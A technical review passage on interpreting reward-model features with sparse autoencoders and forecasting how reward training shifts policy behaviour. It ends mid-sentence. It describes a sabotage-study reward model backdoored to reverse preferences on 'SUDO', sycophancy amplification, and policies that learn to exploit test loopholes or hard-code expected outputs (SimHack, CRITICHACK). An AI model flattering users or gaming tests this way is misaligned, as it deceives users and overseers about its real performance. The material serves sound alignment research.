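Nadaf compared attribution with intervention in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, using components of the network instead of SAE features. Each of the 32 layers has two components, an attention part that moves information between tokens and an MLP that processes each token separately, for a total of 64. A component's attribution was the projection of its output onto the reward direction. Nadaf's library measured the component's causal effect by patching, which meant running the model on the chosen answer but swapping in the component's output from the rejected answer.

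If attribution predicted the effect of patching, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the 64 components would be close to 1. In Skywork it averaged −0.256, with values of −0.445 for a pair about helpfulness, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety. In ArmoRM it averaged −0.027, ranging from −0.282 to 0.125. Each individual correlation comes from a single preference pair, because patching every component took about half an hour per pair. Nadaf therefore treats these values as rough estimates, but considers the overall conclusion that attribution does not predict causal importance to be robust.

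The details raise doubts about what the patches measured. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the MLPs of the last three layers had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.31 points. Chosen and rejected answers about helpfulness differ by only 6.4 points on average, so replacing one answer entirely with the other would normally change the score by much less than 30 points. The patch probably created an input unlike either answer. The library copies activations position by position, so the tenth word of one answer receives the first-layer output for the tenth word of the other, even though the two words may be unrelated.

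Nadaf attributes the tiny effects of the late MLPs to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for whatever is missing. This can't be right for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the output layer come after it. A simpler explanation is that when two answers differ in length, the library copies activations only up to the length of the shorter one. If the chosen answer was longer, its last token kept its original activations. The last MLP affects the score only through that token, so patching it would have done nothing, however much it contributed.

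The experiment provides weaker evidence about SAE features than its headline result suggests, because Nadaf had not yet split the score into features and lists this as the next priority. Nadaf also tested the simplest kind of attribution, which leaves out a component's effects through later layers. The gradient-based attribution that Riggs and Brinkmann used includes those indirect effects, at least approximately, and may predict ablation results better. The result is a good reason to run ablations, but it doesn't show how often attribution fails for features.

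Nadaf also added directions for six concepts, derived from contrasting pairs of texts and not from an SAE, to the hidden state at strengths from −2 to 2. In Skywork, the score rose almost linearly for all six, with slopes from 0.711 points per unit for hedging to 1.002 for agreement. In ArmoRM, the slopes lay between −0.0032 and 0.0079. Most of that difference comes from the scale of the scores, because ArmoRM's scores for chosen and rejected helpfulness answers differ by only 0.08 points on average. One unit of the helpfulness direction moved the score by about 13% of the typical gap between chosen and rejected answers in Skywork and 10% in ArmoRM.

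The Skywork slopes are all between 2.8 and 3 times the cosine similarity between the concept's direction and the reward direction. This is expected if the directions were added close to the output, where the score is linear, in which case the experiment adds little information beyond the cosine. Oddly, adding either the confidence or the hedging direction raised the score, although the two concepts are near opposites. When Nadaf compared a confident and a hedged wording of the same content, Skywork scored the confident one lower. It also scored flattering agreement with a false claim lower than an honest correction, although agreement had the steepest slope of all. These tests used two pairs each and prove little, but they show why adding a direction is no substitute for rewriting the text. The six directions may share a property that Skywork rewards, and random directions built from similar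 texts could have tested for this.

### Suppressing features during scoring

The answer pairs in *SteerRM* are an example of controlled rewriting. GPT-4.1 mini wrote answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type, and then removed the markup without changing the words. The researchers filtered the pairs automatically, read a sample of 50, and kept 500. They ranked SAE features by how much and how consistently their activation rose with the markup, and took the top ten from the first ten layers. Only three of these ten would have made the list with 50 pairs, compared with nine with 1,000 pairs.

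They then set the ten features to zero in six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B while each model scored answers from RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a better answer with a worse one. The better answer has nicer formatting in Easy comparisons, the same formatting in Normal ones, and less attractive formatting in Hard ones. On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The table gives the percentages for Skywork and for the reward model of Tulu 3, an open chatbot project.

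| Reward model | Features suppressed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | None | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Skywork | Ten found in Skywork | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Tulu 3 | None | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| Tulu 3 | Ten found in Tulu 3 | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Tulu 3 | Ten found in Skywork | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |

We would expect this pattern if the suppression removed a preference for formatting. The study did not suppress random features as a control, but random damage would also have pulled Normal accuracy toward 50%, and it barely changed except in the last row. There, suppressing features found in Skywork lowered Tulu 3's accuracy on Normal by about ten points, so those features must affect more in Tulu 3 than a preference for formatting. Even reward models with the same base model can use the same features differently, so each needs its own test.

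The researchers conclude that removing the preference for formatting requires sparse features, because a cruder method failed. When they subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the hidden states, average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. In Skywork, accuracy fell to 20.8% on Easy and rose to 81.5% on Hard, which shows that the subtraction had reversed the preference instead of removing it. A smaller subtraction might have done much better, so the comparison doesn't establish that SAEs are necessary.

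*SteerRM* also reports a test on politeness. In 200 comparisons about mathematics and code, GPT-4.1 mini added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. This recovery is encouraging, but the estimate is very imprecise because the difference is only ten comparisons.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (ICML 2026) examines reward models that reverse a preference even though the content of the answers stays the same. The researchers took pairs of answers that four reward models ranked correctly and altered them until the ranking flipped. In some pairs, GPT-4o reworded the parts the score was most sensitive to. In others, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. The developers of one model, which came from a study of sabotage, had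 trained it to reverse its preferences whenever the word "SUDO" appeared in the prompt.

The researchers used an SAE at layer 12 to find the features whose activation rose most after the alterations, then suppressed them. In the sabotaged model, this restored the correct preference in 95.1% of the "SUDO" pairs from the HH dataset, and the model still ranked 95.6% of the unaltered pairs correctly. A similar intervention on the raw hidden state restored the correct preference in only 0.8%. This is some of the clearest causal evidence about reward-model features, because the researchers knew in advance what triggered the reversal.

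The effects of rewording were harder to undo. In the Skywork model based on Llama, suppression restored 29.5% of the flipped preferences and broke 14.2% of the unaltered ones. In a Skywork model based on Qwen, it restored 44.0%, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped from 83.0% to 59.6%, so the features evidently matter for ordinary judgements too. A small correction that the researchers trained on all SAE features did better, restoring between 81.3% and 100% of the HH preferences that added phrases had flipped. This shows that the features contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the reward model had relied on them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* presents the reliance on brittle features as a hypothesis in its conference abstract, and for the rewording results it remains a hypothesis.

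Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, worked with process reward models, which score each step of a piece of mathematical reasoning. A language model proposed possible next steps, and a search program kept the four partial solutions with the highest scores. To find features that misled the reward model, the researchers compared wrong steps with high scores to all other steps and picked the features whose activations differed most clearly. They then replaced the activation with a series of typical values $v$ and averaged the resulting scores according to how common each value is:

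$$\hat r(x) = \sum_v P(v)\; r(x;\, z_i = v).$$

This cancels the feature's influence without forcing it to zero, so the model never has to score a step with an unnatural activation.

The share of correct final answers, averaged over two reward models and three language models, rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, which has easier word problems. Song and colleagues also adjusted random features as a control, which *SteerRM* lacks. This changed the scores of misleading steps very little, while adjusting the selected features lowered them by about 0.04. Both groups of features went through the same reconstruction, so reconstruction error can't explain the difference. The drop is still small compared with the 0.973 that the faulty step in their main example had scored. The language models themselves were not changed. They solved more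 problems because the search program chose different steps, so the study does not show what a policy would learn from the adjusted scores.

### Choosing training data by feature

Shi and colleagues used a less direct test in their SAFER study. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs of answers. From the features that best separated chosen from rejected answers, they kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety. They used these features to calculate how much safer the chosen answer in each pair looked than the rejected one. They then swapped the labels on the pairs with the highest values and trained new reward models on the altered data.

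For comparison, they also swapped labels on random pairs, and on pairs picked by the difference between the reward model's two scores. The table gives RewardBench accuracy, in percent, after swapping 5% of the labels.

| Basis for picking pairs | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels swapped | 92.30 | 89.39 | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| Random | 92.84 | 84.08 | 93.92 | 84.64 |
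| Score difference | 77.70 | 57.54 | 81.08 | 54.47 |
| Safety features | 71.76 | 91.34 | 75.14 | 90.50 |

Selecting pairs by features lowered safety accuracy the most and didn't lower accuracy on ordinary chat. The simpler approach of having GPT-4o mini rate the pairs left the smaller model's safety accuracy at 91.89%, so selecting by features identified pairs that GPT-4o mini missed. In the opposite experiment, Shi and colleagues dropped the 4% of pairs with the lowest numbers, and safety accuracy rose to 94.20% in the smaller model and 96.46% in the larger one. These gains are less convincing, because the smaller model's safety accuracy ranged from 91.22% to 92.97% when random pairs were removed.

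The experiments show that the 32 features pick out pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. They don't show whether the original reward model used those features to compute its scores, because a label swap changes everything the pair teaches. Shi and colleagues tested this directly for only one feature, which is active on refusals and on text that discourages violence. When they multiplied its activation by five, the scores of chosen answers rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 chat pairs. The rise in the safety pairs is evidence that the feature affects the score, though a fivefold activation may lie far outside the normal range. The chat pairs provide little evidence about the feature's effect, because it was almost inactive there and multiplying its activation by five barely changed it.

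A feature's name does not establish whether it raises or lowers the score, because a feature for caution can count against an answer when the caution is misplaced. In one of their examples, GPT-4o described feature 11702 as emphasising respect, consent and the avoidance of harm, yet the feature was more active in rejected answers. In one of the pairs printed for it, the rejected answer refuses to explain a move in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the chosen one explains it.

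### Features that track a finished solution

A feature can pass every test of its effect on the score and still be mislabeled. The features that Nagilla and colleagues used to separate high-reward from low-reward reasoning illustrate this risk, because they mostly reflected whether a solution was complete.

A feature that responds to whether a text is finished can easily be mistaken for a feature of good reasoning. In an invented example, 90% of high-reward texts are finished, compared with 20% of low-reward texts. The feature is active in 90% of finished texts and 10% of unfinished ones, regardless of reasoning quality. It is therefore active in 82% of high-reward texts and 26% of low-reward texts, a gap of 56 percentage points.

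Comparing only finished texts exposes the problem, because the gap disappears. Editing the texts is a more direct test. If cutting the last two lines from a good solution switches the feature off, and attaching a neat final answer to a wrong one switches it on, then the feature tracks endings. The same edits show what raises the reward model's score. Completeness may well raise it, in which case the feature does affect the score and only its name needs to change.

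A classifier built on SAE features may also detect something other than the property it is meant to detect. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that, for the Llama-based Skywork model, such a classifier was 94.6% accurate at telling original pairs from pairs whose preference flipped after GPT-4o reworded them. A classifier that used raw hidden states was 50.9% accurate, which is about chance. But GPT-4o had edited every flipped pair and none of the original pairs, so the SAE classifier could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. A better test would compare the flipped pairs with pairs that GPT-4o reworded without changing the preference, because both groups would then have its style.

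### What a feature needs before one follows it into a policy

Training a policy takes far more compute than any of these checks, so it makes sense to set a minimum standard first. Removing the feature should move the score in the direction the researcher claims, and adding it at natural strengths should move the score the other way. Both effects should appear in comparison with a run that reconstructs the hidden state without changing any feature. On rewritten pairs not used to find the feature, ablating it should close more of the score gap than ablating nearly all matched random features does. If only a group of features passes, as with the ten for Markdown, researchers should track the group as a whole and not make claims about individual members.

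The researcher should test a feature's name against the closest alternative explanation, such as completeness, length or the style of the model that rewrote the text. They should also define the named property precisely enough for someone to count it in new text, because that count will be used to measure whether the property becomes more or less common in the trained policy's outputs.

At least some of the answers should come from the reference policy, because training can act only on text that the policy writes. For the same reason, it helps to report how large the effect is and how many answers show it, instead of a single average. A feature that adds 1.5 points to 4% of answers has the same average effect as one that adds 0.06 points to every answer, but only the first can lead training to favor some answers over others, because the second raises all scores equally.

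## Predicting what training will do to a rewarded feature

Once researchers know how a feature affects the score, they can predict how reward training will change the matching property in the policy's text. The prediction requires only a sample of the reference policy's answers and their scores, so it takes far less compute than a training run. It relies on an exact solution to the training objective, which real runs only approximate. That solution doesn't include the policy's internal features, so the prediction covers only the text.

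### The ideal trained policy

Reward training seeks the policy with the highest average score after subtracting $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. For a prompt $x$, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ in the objective turns it into

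$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The ideal trained policy is therefore the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

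Take a property that occurs in 10% of the answers to a prompt and adds one point to the score, and suppose that nothing else affects the score. At $\beta = 0.5$, answers with the property get a weight of $e^{2}$, or about 7.39, and all others get a weight of 1. The new share is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 7.39}{0.1 \times 7.39 + 0.9} \approx 45\%.$$

Training has multiplied the odds, the ratio of answers with the property to answers without it, by 7.39. A second property with the same reward that starts in one answer in a million ends up in about seven in a million. Anyone comparing samples from the two policies would call the first property amplified and the second absent, although the reward model gives both the same reward.

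Only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In Nadaf's experiments, chosen and rejected helpfulness answers differed by 6.4 points on average in Skywork and by 0.08 in ArmoRM. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.08 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the lower-scoring one by about 2.2, while a gap of 6.4 multiplies them by $e^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$. A forecast therefore has to use the scores after any rescaling the training program applies.

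### The covariance rule

Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of $g$ is the property's share. Under $\pi^*$ this average is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Subtracting the original share gives the exact change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

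When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$ and $Z$ is close to 1, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g, r).$$

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves both results. Its $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the penalty strength, so a large $\beta$ means strong optimisation.

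The covariance is the rate at which the property's share starts to change as optimisation pressure, $1/\beta$, rises from zero. For a property with share $p$, it equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average score between answers with the property and answers without it. In the first example this is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.09$. At $\beta = 5$ the rule predicts a rise from 10% to 11.8%, and the exact answer is 11.9%. At $\beta = 0.5$ it predicts 28%, but the exact answer is 45%. The rule gives the direction of the first change but estimates the final share poorly when optimisation is strong.

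If an SAE works on the final hidden state, the covariance splits into one term per feature:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) = \sum_j (w_r \cdot d_j)\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, z_j) + \mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, w_r \cdot (h - \hat h)\big).$$

Only one of these terms contains the reward weight of the feature that represents the property. The other terms contain the weights of all the features that tend to be active in the same answers, and can easily outweigh that one. A positive reward weight is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for amplification.

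Suppose a reward model adds 1 point if an answer includes a worked example and subtracts 0.3 points if the answer is long. Suppose also that 90% of the reference policy's answers with a worked example are long.

| Type of answer | Share before training | Score | Weight at β = 0.5 | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with worked example | 18% | +0.7 | 4.06 | 45% |
| Short, with worked example | 2% | +1.0 | 7.39 | 9% |
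| Long, no worked example | 12% | −0.3 | 0.55 | 4% |
| Short, no worked example | 68% | 0.0 | 1.00 | 42% |

Long answers rise from 30% to about 49%, even though the reward model penalises length. Their link with worked examples contributes +0.12 to the covariance, which outweighs the −0.063 from the length penalty and leaves a total of +0.057. If the reward model stopped rewarding worked examples, long answers would fall to about 19%.

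The length penalty still has an effect among answers with a worked example, where the share of long ones falls from 90% to 83%. But long answers become more common overall, so a researcher who only counted them before and after training would wrongly conclude that the reward model rewards length. An ablation would correctly show that it doesn't, but a forecast based on the ablation would wrongly predict fewer long answers.

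### Why equal rewards lead to different fates

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when half the answers have the property and shrinks toward zero as that share approaches 0% or 100%. At $\beta = 0.5$, a reward of one point raises the share from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to 99.9%. If a policy already ends almost every answer with an offer of further help, the number of offers would barely change after training, even if the reward for them were strong.

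A rewarded property also has to vary among answers to the same prompt for training to make it more common, because training compares each answer only with others to that prompt. Suppose again that a property occurs in 10% of all answers and earns one point. If it occurs in 10% of the answers to every prompt, training raises its share to 45%. If it occurs in half the answers to a fifth of the prompts and nowhere else, its share rises to 88% on those prompts and about 18% overall. If it occurs in every answer to a tenth of the prompts and nowhere else, its share stays at 10%. Code blocks might behave like this, since nearly all answers to programming questions contain them and few other answers do.

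For the same reason, one has to calculate the covariance separately for each prompt and then average. Pooling all the answers can produce a large covariance even when there is none within any prompt. If programming answers score three points higher than the rest, for example, code blocks will correlate with the score across the pooled sample, but this difference between prompts does not train the policy to write more of them.

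The strength of the penalty can change the direction of an effect as well as its size. In the table above, short answers with a worked example score highest but are rare at first. At $\beta = 0.5$ the policy moves mostly toward long answers with worked examples because there are so many more of them. At $\beta = 0.1$ the higher score counts for more, and long answers fall back to 31%. At $\beta = 0.05$ they make up only 2%. With the same reward model, long answers therefore become more common under moderate optimisation but nearly disappear under strong optimisation.

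Shapira and colleagues prove that a few unusual answers can cause such a reversal. In their construction, every answer with the property scores 1. Nearly all the others score 0, but a small fraction score much higher. Suppose half the answers have the property, and one in a hundred of the rest scores 5. The property's share rises to 60% at $\beta = 2$ and 52% at $\beta = 1$, but falls to 3% at $\beta = 0.5$, where the exponential makes the rare high-scoring answers outweigh all the others. Average scores alone would have predicted amplification at all three values of $\beta$.

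### When agreement with the user spreads

Shapira and colleagues developed these results to explain sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Let $g$ indicate agreement. The ideal policy is more sycophantic than the reference policy exactly when the covariance between $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$, is positive on average over prompts with a false belief. On a single prompt under weak optimisation, this means that agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. If the reference policy is so accurate that it never agrees with the false belief, rewarding agreement has no effect.

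They also trace the gap in scores back to the people who compared the answers. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, then across pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, the average gap in score equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even if people usually prefer agreement, so counting how often annotators prefer it is not enough to predict what a policy will learn. For example, suppose that 95% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 5% contain dangerous advice and win one comparison in 10,000. Agreement wins 57% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.08, so weak optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer.

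To measure how often reward models favour agreement in practice, the researchers used prompts in which a user either added a wrong guess to a factual question or challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters then scored all the answers. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the rate was similar for all three reward models.

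These figures may overstate or understate the preference for agreement itself, because the two instructions could also have changed the tone, length or confidence of the answers, which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge they did not control for. The forecast also depends on how often the policy would agree on its own, and artificially balanced groups of answers don't show this.

The second experiment tested whether the gap predicts a change in behaviour. The researchers sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap, then applied best-of-$N$ selection to a different language model, sampling $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As $N$ grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others, as predicted. Best-of-$N$ follows a similar covariance rule, with a power of the answer's rank among possible answers in place of $e^{r/\beta}$.

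This is good evidence that the sign of the gap matters under selection, but selection involves no training. For trained policies, Shapira and colleagues report only that one existing model tuned with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than the model it started from. That comparison pools all prompts, so it doesn't test whether the gap predicts the change on each prompt.

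The theorem also gives the smallest correction that would stop a property from spreading. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference policy's answers with and without the property. Subtracting $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every answer with the property keeps its share unchanged. In the example with long answers, this correction is 0.40 points, so the reward model would have to penalise long answers by 0.7 points instead of 0.3 to keep their share at 30%. Shapira and colleagues leave an experimental test of this correction to future work.

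### Making a forecast from samples

Nobody can list every answer a policy might give, so in practice one estimates the reweighted shares from a sample:

1. Choose prompts like those that training will use, and sample $n$ answers to each from the reference policy.
2. Score every answer with the reward model and record whether it has the property.
3. For each prompt, give answer $k$ the weight $w_k = e^{r_k/\beta} / \sum_l e^{r_l/\beta}$.
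4. Add up the weights of the answers that have the property, and average these sums over the prompts.

To estimate how much one feature matters, a researcher can ablate it in the reward model, rescore the existing samples, and repeat the last two steps. The difference between the original forecast and the new one is the feature's predicted contribution, as with the 49% and 19% for long answers. Actual retraining may turn out differently, for instance through reward bias substitution, in which the policy picks up another flawed property in place of the one removed.

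The estimate becomes unreliable when a few answers carry most of the weight. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2},$$

which equals $n$ if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single answer has all the weight. If the scores within a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, then $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is about $n\,e^{-(s/\beta)^2}$ for large samples. With $s = 1$, a thousand answers are worth about 370 at $\beta = 1$ and only 18 at $\beta = 0.5$. A predicted share near 50% would then have a standard error of about 12 percentage points for that prompt. At $\beta = 0.25$ the formula gives far less than one answer, which means that the sample can't support a forecast at all.

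A large effective sample size does not guarantee an accurate forecast either, because it is calculated only from the sampled answers. In the example where one answer in a hundred scores 5, a sample of 20 from that group misses all the high scorers about 82% of the time. The weights then look normal, but the forecast at $\beta = 0.5$ has the wrong direction. Repeating the forecast with larger samples is a useful check, since a forecast that keeps changing as $n$ grows is not yet reliable.

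When the weights are too uneven, the researcher can still report the sign of the covariance, which doesn't involve an exponential, or a forecast for weaker optimisation. If a property is too rare to appear in the sample, the researcher can use rewritten pairs of answers to estimate how much it adds to the score, $\Delta r$. Multiplying the property's odds by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$ then roughly indicates whether it could become common. At $\beta = 0.5$, a one-in-a-million property would have to add almost seven points to the score to appear in half of all answers.

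The exponential also makes errors in learning the reward more harmful. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified case with random vectors as inputs and a true reward that depends on a single hidden direction. A two-layer network first learns the direction from samples weighted by the exponential of their reward, then learns how the reward varies along it. The policy is the exact reweighting by the learned reward, and is judged by the true reward it earns.

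In this setting, $\beta$ has to stay above a threshold while the network is finding the direction, or a few misleading high-reward samples could dominate. $\beta$ can be lower afterwards, but the bound on the policy's loss of reward gets worse as $\beta$ falls. If the true reward has a smooth, rounded peak, halving $\beta$ requires about 45 times as many samples to keep the bound's sampling-error term the same, before counting a coverage factor that can also change. Higuchi and colleagues therefore recommend choosing $\beta$ only from values that keep the bound on the learning error within a set tolerance.

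These are upper bounds for a toy problem without text, preference pairs or SAEs, so the factor of 45 doesn't carry over to a chatbot. More generally, though, a reward model can be accurate on typical answers and still misjudge the few high-scoring ones that determine the final policy. A feature with a small average effect deserves more attention if it is active in those answers.

### A test in robotics

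The closest test of reweighting forecasts against actual training comes from robotics. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained simulated robot arms on scores from Robometer, a reward model that rates attempts from camera images. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer. Under the initial policy, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successful attempts, 0.61 for attempts that opened the wrong drawer, and 0.32 for all attempts. Both outcomes scored above average, so reweighting should make both more common. After training, successes had risen by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the researchers instead trained the same policy on the simulator's record of task completion, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which was within the margin of error.

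In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that only one of three arrangements would make the robot stack the decoy more often. In that arrangement, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, and in the other two they fell from 18% to zero. The predicted direction was correct in all nine comparisons, seven of which were predicted in advance.

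The researchers also compared the predicted and measured sizes of the changes in 26 settings with a restricted policy, which had most of its network frozen. The rank correlation was 0.89 for wrong-object failures. They set the strength of the reweighting to match each training run's actual gain in reward, so the result shows that the formula describes which outcomes change together, but not that it can predict how far training will go.

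The stacking forecast also relied on knowledge of the policy. It compared the scores of decoy stacks with those of correct stacks, rather than with those of all attempts, because the initial policy chose a cube by its position and training could mostly just shift probability between the two kinds of stack. The exact solution assumes that training can change the probability of each answer independently, which isn't true of a neural network. With a language model, it is much harder to tell which answers training can make more likely at the expense of which others.

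### How real training departs from the ideal

Many training runs stop well before they reach the reweighted policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the speed of learning depends on how much the scores vary among the answers the policy is likely to give to the same prompt. If those scores are nearly equal, the training signal is close to zero and stays small. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores for each prompt, averaged over the training prompts, so this minimum doubles if $V$ falls to an eighth.

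The same variance limits the first change in every property's share, since a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}.$$

Razin and colleagues tested the effect on the small open language model Pythia-2.8B, using ArmoRM's scores as a stand-in for true preferences. They trained five reward models that ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. They also built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores so close together that their variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. The policy trained on this sixth model improved more slowly, even when measured by ArmoRM. Across the reward models, the increase in ArmoRM's score after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's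 own answers. The exact figures mean little with so few reward models, one of them designed to train the policy slowly, but the ordering agrees with the theory.

The study measured average reward, not how often any property appeared, so it is only indirect evidence about features. Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so training on the same reward model can raise average reward quickly for one policy and slowly for another. If a feature does not become more common in one policy, the training may have been too short, and the feature could still become more common in another policy trained for just as long.

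Real training can also favour one of two behaviours that earn the same reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this in language models trained on programming tasks with a loophole. The reward came from running tests, not from a learned reward model, and an answer could earn full marks by solving the problem or by exploiting the loophole. The researchers recorded 325 training runs and defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half the sampled answers used the loophole.

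Some policies that rarely used the loophole before training came to use it most of the time much sooner than others that started with a higher rate. The timing also depended on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per prompt, even when the initial policy was the same. The shift came earlier with easy problems first than with many other orders, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped at the end, where few correct solutions competed with the exploits.

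This rules out using the initial rate to predict timing. Deng and colleagues did not test the reweighting forecast, which predicts a final share rather than a time, but their results are hard to reconcile with it. Suppose 1% of the answers to a problem exploit the loophole, 20% are correct, and the rest fail. Exploits and correct answers earn the same reward, so exact reweighting keeps their ratio at 1 to 20, and exploits never exceed 5% however strong the optimisation. Exploits could take over only on problems where they started out more common than correct answers.

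In one version of the experiment, the prompt showed the model a few example tests, and any program that passed them earned full marks. At first, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common and programs with hard-coded expected outputs were much rarer, but the hard-coded programs came to dominate. Again, the two kinds earn the same reward, so exact reweighting would have left their ratio unchanged on each problem. Hard-coding probably gained ground because it works on almost any problem with visible tests, so reinforcing it on one problem makes the shared network more likely to do it on others. Reinforcing an ordinary wrong program that happens to pass has no such effect on other problems.

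Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the rate of each behavior on each prompt and learns from past runs how a reward on one prompt changes behavior on the rest. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the results of eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of median onset were off by 11.3% on average. The simulator needs reference runs from the same set of problems, so it can't replace a forecast made before any training. But it shows that much of what the initial policy doesn't determine can be predicted from the training set-up.

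Chance also affects what a policy learns. A rare property has to appear in the sampled answers before training can reinforce it, and the runs recorded by Deng and colleagues averaged about 59,000 answers each. A one-in-a-million property would appear in only about 6% of runs that size, so most policies would never be able to learn it, but an early lucky sample could let it spread in one of them. Even for common exploits, runs with identical settings differed a lot. Using five runs of a set-up to estimate the median onset in five others gave an average error of 23.5%. A single trained policy that contradicts a forecast may therefore just be an unusual run, and it takes several runs with different random seeds to tell.

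## Measuring the same feature in the reward model and the policy

To find out what became of a reward-model feature in the policy, researchers need a way to compare features across the two networks. Training a separate SAE on each network doesn't provide one.

An SAE starts from random weights, and nothing in its training ties a concept to a position in the dictionary. Swapping the positions of features 12 and 500 changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss. Feature 500 might therefore respond to apologies in one SAE and to French street names in another, even if both were trained on the same layer of the same model. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi and colleagues note that feature 2026 in one crosscoder need not correspond to feature 2026 in another, even when both include the same base model. Retraining can also change which features exist, so one dictionary may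 have a single feature for apologies while another has separate ones for "sorry" and "I apologise".

Comparing directions instead of index numbers works only if both networks use the same coordinates. A reward model and a policy built from the same base model start with the same coordinates, but they can have different bases because the reward model receives only text from the policy. For example, the hidden state has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,048 in Qwen3-1.7B, so the dot product of a direction in one with a direction in the other is undefined. Even if two models with different bases had hidden states of the same width, the seventh entry in one would have no particular relation to the seventh entry in the other.

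### Reading the policy's answers with the reward model

One option avoids matching altogether. The researcher gives the same prompts to the reference policy and the trained policy, runs both sets of answers through the reward model, and compares how active its features are. If the SAE reads the final hidden state, averaging the earlier decomposition of the score over the two sets gives

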